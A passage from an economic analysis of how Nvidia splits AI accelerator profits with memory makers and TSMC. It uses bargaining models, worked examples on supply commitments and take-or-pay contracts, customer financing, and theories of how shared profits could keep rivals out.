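Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that this result depends on what the firms earn while they negotiate. If neither side earns anything during the dispute, a threat to leave for good is believable only when leaving pays more than staying. The firms would then split the $33,000 evenly, at $16,500 each, whether the memory maker's outside option was $5,000 or $11,000. Above $16,500, each extra dollar of outside option would raise the memory maker's share by a dollar.

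Memory makers can switch wafers to ordinary DRAM within months, as SK Hynix did in 2026, and they earn money from it in the meantime, so the first calculation fits them better. In both calculations, a supplier never accepts less than its outside option, which explains much of what happened to memory prices.

### Several suppliers at once

Nvidia negotiates with memory makers, TSMC and many smaller suppliers in the same months. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, modelled this by having each pair of firms reach a Nash bargain, taking all other deals as given. Economists call the method "Nash-in-Nash" because the deals together also form a Nash equilibrium, in which no pair would want to change its own deal given the others. Competition authorities use it to predict the effects of mergers, for example between hospitals that negotiate with the same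 insurers.

Take the same $33,000 surplus, but now the vendor needs one memory maker and one foundry and can replace neither. All outside options are zero and the weights are equal. Each supplier gets half of what is left after the vendor has paid the other one:

memory maker's gain = ½ × (33,000 − foundry's gain)
foundry's gain = ½ × (33,000 − memory maker's gain)

The solution is $11,000 for each supplier, which leaves $11,000 for the vendor.

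This assumes that the vendor pays the foundry only if the chips are built. Suppose instead that the vendor has promised to pay the foundry whatever happens. If its deal with the memory maker then failed, the vendor would lose the whole $33,000, because it would still owe the foundry. The memory maker gets half of that, $16,500. If the vendor has made the same promise to the memory maker, the foundry also gets $16,500, and the vendor is left with nothing. Real commitments are less rigid, but a vendor that has promised to pay one supplier still bargains from a weaker position with the others.

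Nvidia keeps between 80% and 90% of the rent, far more than the third in the example, so its suppliers must be easier to replace than in the example or must bargain less hard. The method also has a weakness here, because Nvidia would renegotiate its wafer orders with TSMC if talks with the memory makers collapsed, and Nash-in-Nash rules that out.

### Two markups on one chip

So far the firms have divided a surplus of fixed size, but in practice the way they set the price can shrink it. In the next invented example, a supplier sells a vendor a part that costs 20 thousand dollars to make. The part is the only cost of making an accelerator, and buyers want 100 − P accelerators at a price of P thousand dollars.

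| Arrangement | Price of the part | Price of the chip | Chips sold | Supplier's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm does both steps | none | 60 | 40 | 1,600 together | |
| Each firm adds a markup | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Part at cost, plus a fixed payment of 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 600 |

In the second row, the supplier charges 60, three times its cost, and the vendor adds a markup of 20. When the vendor sets its price, it ignores the 40 in profit that the supplier loses on every unsold chip. Economists call this double marginalisation. Buyers pay a third more than they would to a single monopolist, and the two firms together earn 1,200 instead of 1,600.

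A fixed payment solves the problem. The supplier sells the part at cost, so the vendor chooses the price that a single firm would choose, and the supplier takes its profit as a lump sum. Any payment between 800 and 1,200 leaves neither firm worse off than in the second row. The Nash formula picks one from that range, using the profits in the second row as the outside options:

800 + ½ × (1,600 − 800 − 400) = 1,000

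Double marginalisation reduces the number of chips sold only if the firms could make more. If the factories can make only 20, the market-clearing price is 80, and the price of the part only determines how the two firms divide 1,200. The industry was in roughly that position in 2026. In August, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70% (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The two markups will start to reduce chip sales once new plants open and supply loosens.

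### Why memory makers could raise their prices

Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia still expected gross margins in the mid-seventies despite rising input costs. By May 2026 memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. CIO Dive reports that the research firm Gartner forecast smaller rises for 2026, of 125% for DRAM and 243% for NAND flash, the memory used for storage. Gartner's figures are probably lower because they average over a whole year and include contracts signed earlier.

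We can estimate how much of the rise in HBM prices came from the outside option. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary server memory. A memory maker therefore gives up about three gigabytes of other memory for each gigabyte of HBM it sells. Nishball and colleagues put the price of LPDDR5X for phones at $6 to $7 per gigabyte in early 2026 and expected it to reach about $13 by the end of the year.

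| | Ordinary memory, per gigabyte | Sales given up for each gigabyte of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | $6.50 | about $20 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | $13 | about $39 |

Older estimates put HBM at $15 to $17 per gigabyte. By early 2026, a wafer of HBM sold at that price brought in less than a wafer of phone memory, so no memory maker would have signed a new contract on those terms. Bernstein forecasts $53 for HBM4 in 2027, only $14 above the $39 at which HBM would match phone memory's revenue per wafer, and some of that $14 covers the extra work of stacking and testing. The option of making phone memory instead therefore accounts for more than half of the rise from $16.60 to $53. This estimate is rough because it assumes that HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as phone memory. That ratio comes from an older generation of HBM, and HBM4 probably needs even more.

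Nvidia is the only large customer for Rubin's SOCAMM modules, which makes them a clearer test of bargaining power. The memory makers still don't have to accept a low price, because they can sell the same chips to phone companies without putting them on a module. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026, a little more than phone makers did, and they expect the SOCAMM price to keep following the phone price.

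The number of sellers stayed the same. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also dominated DRAM in 2023, when SK Hynix made a heavy loss. The three suppliers had a poor outside option that year because ordinary memory was in surplus.

### Nvidia's margin reset

Nvidia lowered its gross margin forecasts on 26 August 2026. Kress told analysts to expect 74% in the October quarter, 71% to 72% in the January quarter, and 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027). Analysts had expected 74.77% for the October quarter (TrendForce, *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge*, 2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia had decided to "rip the band-aid off" (Moriarty, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, 2026). Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices would rise further.

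The October margin came in at 74.8%, above the forecast. Nvidia nevertheless kept its forecast of 71% to 72% for the January quarter, on expected revenue of $130.0 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Compared with a margin of 75%, the middle of that range costs Nvidia

130 × (0.75 − 0.715) = $4.55 billion

in a single quarter. Most of this is probably a real loss to Nvidia, because its price increases take effect only in the following quarter. Some of it may come from Rubin, which contains more memory than Blackwell and whose early production is likely to waste more parts.

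Kress argued that the memory shortage is partly good news, since it is "a symptom of the same demand surge" that drives Nvidia's growth. But under the bargaining formula, a vendor may gain nothing from such a surge. In the invented case, suppose the AI boom raises the memory maker's outside option from $5,000 to $11,000 and the joint surplus by $6,000, to $39,000. The memory maker then takes the whole increase and gets $19,000, while the vendor gets $20,000, the same as before the boom.

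Nvidia's forecast looks much like this. The January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the fair comparison is per week:

| Per week | October quarter | January quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.91 billion | $9.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.25 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Gross profit | $6.66 billion | $6.64 billion |

Revenue and costs are each growing by about $0.4 billion a week. But Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously. It forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and reported $115.8 billion, so its profit in the January quarter may well be higher.

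### What Nvidia passes on to its customers

Nvidia's customers will pay part of the cost. Companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle have told them that prices will rise, in many cases by more than 15%, on systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory. Cloud companies in turn pass costs on to their own customers. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Amazon Web Services had already raised its GPU prices by 20%.

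As the Rubin rack prices showed, Nvidia's profit can rise while its margin falls. Take a product that sold for $100 in the October quarter and cost Nvidia $25.20. If Nvidia's margin settles at 72.5%, the middle of its forecast for fiscal 2028, its profit depends on the average price rise across everything it sells:

| Average price rise | New price | Nvidia's cost | Nvidia's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
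| None | $100.00 | $27.50 | $72.50 |
| 3.2% | $103.20 | $28.40 | $74.80 |
| 15% | $115.00 | $31.60 | $83.40 |

Any average price rise above about 3% increases Nvidia's profit per product, even at the lower margin. At 15%, customers would pay $15 more for a product that used to sell for $100, of which $6.40 would cover Nvidia's higher costs and $8.60 would be extra profit. The average is probably well below 15%, because the reported figure applies to servers and only "in many cases", and Nvidia also sells networking equipment and graphics cards. Assemblers may also have included higher prices for parts they buy themselves. But the average would have to be very low for the memory makers' gains to come mainly at the expense of Nvidia's profit.

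Fortune reads the price rises as a sign of the memory makers' leverage over Nvidia, but they are also a sign of Nvidia's leverage over its own customers. In a shortage, a seller that already charges the most buyers will pay can't pass on a cost increase, because higher part costs don't make buyers willing to pay more. If Nvidia can raise prices by 15% and still sell everything it makes, it was previously charging less than buyers would have paid, as Rubin rental prices also suggested. The memory shortage gave Nvidia a reason for raising prices that customers would easily accept. In May, Nishball and colleagues had predicted that customers would accept a margin on SOCAMM for much the same reason.

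### Samsung's approval as a second source

A vendor can also improve its own outside option by approving another supplier. In the invented case, suppose the vendor qualifies a second memory maker, and that this raises the vendor's outside option from $12,000 to $22,000 when it negotiates with the first one. The first memory maker's gain falls by half of the difference, or $5,000:

| First memory maker's gain | Ordinary memory cheap | Ordinary memory expensive |
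|---|---|---|
| No other approved maker | $13,000 | $16,000 |
| Second approved maker with spare capacity | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Second approved maker, but its plants are full | $13,000 | $16,000 |

The last row is the same as the first. If the second maker is already selling everything it can produce, the vendor can't use it to replace the first maker's deliveries, so the vendor's outside option stays at $12,000.

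Samsung's experience fits this. The press reported in 2024 that its HBM3E had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Nvidia did not approve Samsung's 12-layer version until around September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung announced it. In that time SK Hynix supplied most of Nvidia's HBM, and Micron, which had passed earlier, had much less capacity. After the approval, Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose by about half within two quarters.

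HBM prices rose, although the theory predicts that a new approved supplier should bring them down. By the time Samsung had Nvidia's approval, all three makers could sell ordinary memory at prices that made HBM look cheap, and none had capacity to spare. So approving Samsung seems to have given Nvidia more HBM rather than a discount. The extra supply was still worth a lot in 2026, because Samsung was already shipping HBM4 while SK Hynix was struggling to get its own approved. Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August and sold $20 billion of it in Rubin's first quarter of sales, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

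If ordinary memory becomes cheap again, the price effect should appear, and Nvidia is preparing a custom memory design, NVHBM, that may strengthen it. The design moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between memory and processor, from the processor into the bottom layer of the HBM stack. Nvidia claims up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% less power, according to TrendForce. We infer that the commercial effect could be as important. If Nvidia designs the most difficult layer, the three makers' products become more alike and easier to swap. A stack built to Nvidia's design is also harder to sell to anyone else, which weakens the maker's outside option once it has made the stack. Nvidia is also offering the design to other chip companies, starting with Amazon, which would reduce this second effect. The first Nvidia chips that could use NVHBM are due in 2028.

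### Why TSMC charges so little

TSMC seems to have more bargaining power than any memory maker. It makes nearly all leading-edge chips, and Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, MediaTek and Amazon's chip unit are competing for its 3-nanometre wafers. Yet Nishball and colleagues found in May 2026 that prices had stayed relatively stable.

The Nash formula handles this case badly. In the estimate for the B200 chip, TSMC's rent was $670 and Nvidia's was $19,100. If both outside options were zero, TSMC's bargaining weight would be

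670 ÷ (670 + 19,100) = 3.4%

The same calculation gives the memory makers 7%. TSMC's weight of 3.4% doesn't explain the split, even though Nvidia can't replace TSMC, because we can fit any split by choosing the right weight. A more accurate explanation is that TSMC hardly bargains over the surplus. It charges roughly the same for a wafer whoever buys it. If Nvidia cancelled an order, AMD would probably take the wafers at a similar price, so TSMC's outside option is close to the $670 it already earns.

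TSMC has a lot of room to charge more. Nvidia pays about $2,000 for the dies and packaging in a B200, which sells for $30,000, so if both prices doubled, the increase would be less than 7% of the chip's selling price.

TSMC has started to use a little of its room to raise prices. In June 2026 its finance chief told the BBC that price rises were possible but ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" ones (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC does not rule out price rises*). In July Nikkei Asia reported a rise of 5% to 10% for 2027, covering both advanced and older processes. Its sources attributed this to the cost of materials, equipment and overseas plants, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026, *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%*). Customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered will reportedly pay another 10% to 15% (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of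 up to 25% on chip production services*).

Even a 25% rise would add only about $500 to a B200, while the move from older HBM prices to Bernstein's $53 adds about $10,300 to a Rubin accelerator. So TSMC's restraint still needs an explanation, and people have offered five.

Long relationships may help explain TSMC's restraint on prices. Designing a chip for its process takes years, and customers must commit long before they know what the wafers will cost. If TSMC raised prices sharply once they were locked in, they would hesitate to commit next time. But relationships alone can't explain that restraint, because Kress also spoke of "long-standing deep relationships" with the three memory makers, and they raised their prices several-fold. The difference may be that memory follows common standards, so a buyer risks less by choosing one maker.

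**Protection in downturns.** TSMC aims to keep its profits up in bad years, and Nishball and colleagues point out that the same policy limits its gains in good ones. The companies' financial accounts support this explanation best. From 2022 to 2025, TSMC's operating margin was much steadier than SK Hynix's, and TSMC kept more of each dollar of sales over the whole period. Steady prices therefore didn't cost it much compared with a memory maker's policy, though the memory boom of 2026 may reverse that comparison.

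Nishball and colleagues think TSMC holds back on pricing partly to avoid a backlash from regulators. Nobody has produced direct evidence for this, and it doesn't easily explain why the memory makers have held back less. American prosecutors fined Samsung and Hynix in 2005 for fixing DRAM prices, which should have made them at least as careful as TSMC. But the explanation could still be partly right, because a near-sole supplier is an easier target for regulators than one of three.

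TSMC's dependence on large customers can limit its prices, because a customer that feels exploited can pay for an alternative. Suppose a hypothetical customer spends $10 billion a year on wafers, on which TSMC earns $3 billion of rent. Raising the price by 50% for two years brings in an extra $10 billion. If the customer then moves a third of its orders to another foundry for ten years, TSMC loses $1 billion a year, which cancels the gain. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) also reports a debate about whether the 2027 increases will let Intel and others charge more, which would make it easier for them to pay for new plants.

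This explanation also fits how TSMC structured its new prices. Most of its advanced wafers go into products other than AI chips, such as Apple's phones, which can't absorb large increases as easily. With a small general increase and a premium on additional high-performance orders, the AI companies that need wafers most urgently pay most of the increase.

TSMC may be charging too little by mistake. Nishball and colleagues argue that its customers earn very high margins that it could claim for itself, and that some would even welcome higher prices, as Huang suggested in 2024. The 2027 price increases only weakly support this argument. TSMC did raise prices within months, but *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the decision "not opportunistic", and the basic increase seems to follow costs. The premium on extra orders looks more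 like an attempt to charge for scarcity.

We can't tell from prices alone whether TSMC's pricing restraint is a mistake. Whether it pays depends on how long the shortage lasts and how many customers would leave if TSMC raised prices, and TSMC knows more about both than outsiders do. The policy becomes harder to defend the longer the shortage lasts, and Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least early 2028.

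Nishball and colleagues think TSMC is more likely to ask for long-term agreements, in which customers guarantee their orders and pay in advance, than to make up the difference through much higher wafer prices.

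## How to read the supply contracts: commitments, prepayments and risk

Long-term agreements cover years of Nvidia's purchases. By October 2026 the company had promised its suppliers $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for that quarter. A total like this can combine several kinds of promise that divide risk between buyer and supplier differently.

| Form | The promise | What the supplier gets | What the buyer gets |
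|---|---|---|---|
| Firm order | Buy a set quantity by a set date | A sure sale, usually some months ahead | Delivery on a known date |
| Take-or-pay | Pay for a minimum quantity, even without collecting it | Income in a slump | A claim on supply for years |
| Capacity reservation | Keep part of a plant free for the buyer | A fee or a minimum order | Time to decide which chips to make |
| Prepayment | Pay before delivery | Cash for new machines | Priority or a lower price |
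| Long-term price agreement | Fix a price, or a formula for it, for years | Protection if prices fall | Protection if prices rise |

One contract often contains several of these terms. A take-or-pay contract with the foundry GlobalFoundries committed AMD to buying a minimum number of wafers in 2012. When PC sales fell, AMD no longer needed all the wafers, and it paid GlobalFoundries $320 million to get out of part of the commitment.

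Hemlock, an American maker of polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells and chips, sold to the German solar company SolarWorld at prices fixed years ahead. Then the market price collapsed and SolarWorld stopped buying. In 2016 an American court ordered SolarWorld to pay almost $800 million, and the company filed for insolvency the following year. So a take-or-pay contract protects a supplier only if the buyer can still pay in a slump. Huang made a similar point on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), saying that suppliers could rely on Nvidia's orders because of its balance sheet.

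### Where the promises appear in the accounts

American accounting rules generally keep a promise to buy off the balance sheet until the goods arrive. The buyer discloses the total in a note to its accounts, usually called "Commitments and contingencies". Any part of the deal that has already cost money appears elsewhere. Most of the figures below come from *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a page on an anonymous website that quotes Nvidia's quarterly report. The inventory figure comes from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

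| Item | Where it appears | Nvidia, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity commitments | Note only | $50.3 billion |
| Agreements to rent cloud computing | Note only | $26 billion |
| Inventory | Asset | $19.8 billion |
| Payments to suppliers in advance | Asset | $3.5 billion |
| Expected losses on orders it no longer needs | Liability | $2.8 billion |

Nvidia's prepayments had fallen from $5.0 billion over the previous nine months. The website attributes this to the write-off of the H20 chip, but prepayments also shrink when suppliers deliver goods and deduct the advance from the bill, which is probably the main reason. Suppliers record the same prepayments in their own accounts. Micron held only $146 million of customers' prepayments in late 2025, about 4% of what Nvidia had prepaid to all its suppliers, so Nvidia can't have paid Micron for much memory in advance.

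Nvidia's note gives one total for manufacturing, supply and capacity. It doesn't name the suppliers, split the total between memory, wafers and packaging, or give the cancellation terms. It also doesn't show whether any supplier has promised Nvidia priority or exclusivity, which matters for whether the contracts keep rivals out. According to Nvidia's annual reports, some agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay costs the supplier has already incurred. Part of the total may therefore be less binding than a take-or-pay contract, but outsiders can't tell how much.

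### From $50 billion to $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments had already grown by 63% between July and October 2025, so they were about $31 billion in July. The next table compares each later total with Nvidia's cost of revenue in the same quarter.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue | Quarters of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
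| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | about $17 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The first four totals come from Nvidia's filings and its finance chief's commentary, and the last from Shilov. Growth in sales explains only part of the increase, because Nvidia's costs roughly doubled over the year while its commitments rose almost eightfold. Nvidia is therefore ordering much further ahead.

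When Nvidia published the January total in February 2026, it said it had secured supply to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". Kress said the jump from $119 billion to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement", according to Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*. 정 (2026) identifies the contracts as long-term supply deals with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in the Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*.

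A total in dollars also depends on both price and quantity. Commitments rose by $160 billion in the July quarter. If Nvidia had spent all of that on HBM4, it would have bought enough for about 10 million Rubin accelerators at Bernstein's forecast price of $53 per gigabyte, or 33 million at the older price of $16.60. Nvidia doesn't publish its contract prices or whether they are fixed, so we can't convert the commitments into a number of chips.

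The payment dates have also moved later. In October 2025, Nvidia expected to pay almost all of the $50.3 billion by January 2027. A year later, Kress said the supply agreements ran through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

We can work out a rough schedule for the $390 billion from Nvidia's forecasts. Kerravala reports that the company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, from about $424 billion to $741 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5%, the goods would cost Nvidia 27.5% of that revenue.

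| Period | Estimated cost of goods |
|---|---|
| January 2027 quarter | $37 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | $204 billion |
| Left for fiscal 2029 and later | $149 billion |

At least a third of the commitments would then be for goods Nvidia will sell after January 2028. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the existing commitments cover everything Nvidia sells until then, with no new orders and no sales from stock.

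The anonymous website puts AMD's commitments at $12.2 billion, about a quarter of Nvidia's in October 2025. But relative to their size, the two companies were ordering about equally far ahead. AMD's cost of revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $17 billion, so its commitments covered nearly three quarters of a year, compared with 3.3 quarters for Nvidia. AMD would need commitments of about $58 billion at its 2025 costs to match Nvidia's 13.4 quarters.

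Broadcom is harder to compare. It places the orders for Google's TPUs, so some of the commitments behind a TPU may be in Broadcom's accounts and some in Google's, where they would be mixed with spending on servers and buildings.

### Two times that demand fell short

Nvidia had ordered too many graphics chips when PC sales slowed and cryptocurrency mining became less profitable in 2022. It took a charge of $1.34 billion in the quarter that ended in July, and its gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5%. The charge consisted of $570 million for goods in stock, $650 million for orders with suppliers that exceeded expected demand, and $122 million for warranties. So more than half of the loss on excess supply came from goods that Nvidia had not yet received. It took a further charge of $702 million the next quarter, largely because of weak demand for data-centre chips in China.

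The second case was the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. When the American government began to require a licence to export it in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations, about 10% of that quarter's revenue. The H20 chips it wrote off, described earlier, accounted for $1.9 billion of this, and the rest was presumably for parts and for orders it had already placed. Nvidia later received some licences, but by October it had sold only about $50 million of H20 chips under them.

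Both times, Nvidia paid for its own mistaken forecast or bad luck, and its suppliers were largely protected. The sums were small by Nvidia's current standards. The H20 charge equals about 6% of operating income in the October 2026 quarter. But the H20 was one product for one country, and Nvidia now has far larger commitments that run for years.

### What a 30% fall in demand would cost

Suppose a vendor plans to sell 100 accelerators at $1,000 each. For each one, it pays $100 for memory and $200 for everything else. The memory maker has already spent $3,000 on its plant, and the memory for each accelerator costs it another $20 in materials and labour. Demand then falls by 30%, so the vendor sells only 70.

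Without a take-or-pay clause, the vendor buys 70 parts and the memory maker's sales fall by $3,000. With the clause, the vendor pays for all 100, and we assume the memory maker doesn't make the 30 unneeded parts. In the third case, there is no long-term contract, and the slump also halves the price of memory to $50 a part.

| Case | Memory maker's profit | Vendor's profit | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
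| Demand as planned | $5,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 |
| 30% fall, price fixed, no take-or-pay | $2,600 | $49,000 | $51,600 |
| 30% fall, no long-term contract | −$900 | $52,500 | $51,600 |
| 30% fall, price fixed, take-or-pay | $5,600 | $46,000 | $51,600 |

The fall in demand costs the two firms a combined $23,400 in every case, and the contract determines how they split that loss. With take-or-pay at a fixed price, the memory maker ends up $6,500 better off than with no contract. Of that, $3,500 comes from the fixed price on the 70 parts the vendor uses and $3,000 from being paid for the 30 it doesn't. So in a memory slump, the price clause can matter more than the quantity clause.

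The vendor can also absorb the loss more easily than the memory maker. The contract lowers the vendor's profit by 12%, but the memory maker would lose money without it. This helps to explain why a memory maker would want such a contract before building a plant, and why a vendor with Nvidia's margins can afford to offer one. In return, the vendor gets memory when it is scarce, possibly at far below the market price.

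Applied to Nvidia's commitments, a 30% shortfall would leave it with up to

0.3 × 390 = $117 billion

of goods it didn't need. That is about one and a half times its operating income in the October 2026 quarter. The actual loss would probably be much lower. Nvidia could use some of the memory in later products, sell some of it, or negotiate delays, and it may be able to cancel some of the orders. But the suppliers would have little reason to be generous if their other customers were cutting orders at the same time.

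### How Nvidia supports its customers

These commitments make sense only if customers keep buying, and Nvidia uses its own money to help them do so. Tunguz (2026), an investor's analysis of the July quarter, finds that customers took 60 days on average to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. At that quarter's sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit.

Nvidia had also bought $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups, neoclouds and other companies, many of which buy its chips. It rents computing back from cloud companies under agreements worth $29 billion. Nvidia says it needs this computing for research, but the rent also gives the cloud companies a steady income.

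Guarantees are the newest form of support. A neocloud often needs a data centre before it has the credit rating to lease one, so Nvidia promises to cover part of the lease obligation if the neocloud defaults. Peddie reports that such guarantees for cloud partners' leases came to at most $3.5 billion in July 2026. In August Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years and, with limited exceptions, use only Nvidia equipment there.

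Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia has given a residual value guarantee, which covers the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. For example, if a tenant leaves while lenders are still owed $6 billion on a building that is worth $4 billion without the tenant, the guarantor pays the $2 billion difference. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, the guarantee also covers the cost of power and transmission equipment.

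Nvidia estimates that each generation of its chips at the Ohio site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72%, that is $108 billion to $144 billion of gross profit, so one generation could earn more than the maximum cost of the guarantee. But Nvidia would earn that profit only if OpenAI could pay for the chips, and Nvidia is most likely to have to pay out on the guarantee if OpenAI can't.

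The guarantee takes effect in stages as the data centres are completed, the first of them in fiscal 2029. It also depends on progress with financing, land, power and chip orders, conditions that Kress disclosed in November, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She reportedly also cut the guarantee from a planned $250 billion while Huang was still in charge. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees at $118 billion.

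Larger published totals are hard to compare, and none is an estimate of what Nvidia would lose in a slump. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls the company something of a central bank for these customers. Shilov puts commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion combined, leaving $150 billion for customers. Tunguz's total of $581 billion includes shares Nvidia already owns, supply orders it will probably use, and guarantees it may never have to pay.

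### Is the demand circular?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because Nvidia funds the companies that buy its chips. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue and reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has swapped the chips for shares. The sales then look like evidence of strong demand, and Nvidia may order more memory as a result.

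Lending to customers ended badly for some suppliers in the telecoms boom of the 1990s. By 2000, Lucent, an American maker of network equipment, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion of credit. When the boom ended, several of those customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their future orders.

Tunguz's figures partly support the criticism. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the July quarter, while its other data-centre sales grew by 25%. Most of the customers that need Nvidia's help are in the second group, but that group also includes governments, ordinary companies and some hyperscalers' cloud businesses, so Nvidia's support explains only part of the faster growth.

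Kress responded to the criticism on the August call, saying that the investments would earn excellent returns and that Nvidia's risk was "limited" (Fortune, 2026). She said AI labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, and that if one of them cut its plans, Nvidia could use the equipment elsewhere because the platform was "fungible and durable".

This is a good answer if a single customer fails, because another buyer would take the chips while they are scarce. Rising rents for old H100s suggest that there were plenty of buyers in 2026. But the same scarcity makes the investments more expensive than they look. If Nvidia could have sold the chips in the invented example to someone else for cash, its stake cost it the full $10 billion, not $2.5 billion.

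Kress's answer is weaker if demand falls everywhere at once. Losing all the AI labs' business would cut sales by about a quarter, a little less than the 30% in the worked example, and the labs' troubles would probably spread to the neoclouds that rent chips to them. Nvidia would then have fewer customers to take its spare chips, its shares in customers would lose value, and lenders could call on its guarantees. It would still owe the memory makers for parts it had ordered on the old forecast. Its commitments to suppliers and its support for customers therefore both depend largely on AI demand holding up, and from fiscal 2029, when the first Ohio guarantees are due to start, it could lose on both at once.

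## How to test whether shared profits keep rivals out

Nvidia's accounts don't disclose whether any supplier has promised to favour it over other chip designers, but a supplier might favour it without a promise. If a supplier earns more from a dominant vendor than it would in a competitive market, and would lose that extra income if a rival entered and drove accelerator prices down, then it would lose money by helping the rival. It might therefore turn the rival away or serve it last. Economists call it foreclosure when a rival competes less because it can't get an input, or gets it only on worse terms.

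A supplier that favours one vendor gives up sales to that vendor's rivals. Shared profits can therefore keep rivals out only if the vendor can afford to make up for the supplier's loss, which can be checked partly by arithmetic.

### How shared profits can block entry

*Raising Retailers' Profits* (Asker and Bar-Isaac, 2014) explains how sharing profits with retailers can keep rivals out. Manufacturers often pass some of their profit to retailers through loyalty rebates, fees for shelf space, or minimum prices that stop shops undercutting each other. Google's payments to Apple to be the default search engine are a similar transfer.

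*Vertical Practices Facilitating Exclusion* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, contains the full model. An incumbent manufacturer sells through several identical retailers and pays each of them every period. A newcomer needs at least one retailer to stock its product and can offer to pay for this. If one retailer accepts, the newcomer enters for good, the two manufacturers compete, and profits fall. The incumbent then stops paying the retailers because it can no longer keep the newcomer out. No contract forbids a retailer to accept the newcomer's offer, but each one weighs the offer against the payments it would lose.

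Asker and Bar-Isaac point out that a dominant buyer could share profits with its suppliers to the same end. Suppose n suppliers could each serve a newcomer, and ignore the newcomer's set-up costs. Exclusion is then possible if

(industry profit without entry − incumbent's profit after entry) ÷ n ≥ entrant's profit

Suppose a dominant vendor earns a profit of 100 a year. If a rival enters, the vendor earns 55, the rival earns 15, and buyers gain the other 30 through lower prices. Entry would cost the vendor 45 a year, so it would pay up to that much to prevent it. The rival would pay a supplier up to 15, its whole profit, to serve it. Since the rival needs only one supplier, the vendor has to pay 15 to every supplier that could serve the rival.

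| Suppliers able to serve the rival | Cost of paying them all | Vendor's gain from exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | −15 |

Exclusion earns the vendor a good profit if it has to pay one supplier, but only breaks even if it has to pay three. An accelerator needs both foundry capacity and memory, so the vendor can exclude a rival by cutting off its supply of either one. Paying a sole foundry costs 15, while paying three memory makers costs 45. TSMC therefore matters more for exclusion than SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, although the memory makers collect more of the rent. The vendor may have to pay fewer than three memory makers, because one whose plants are full can't serve the rival.

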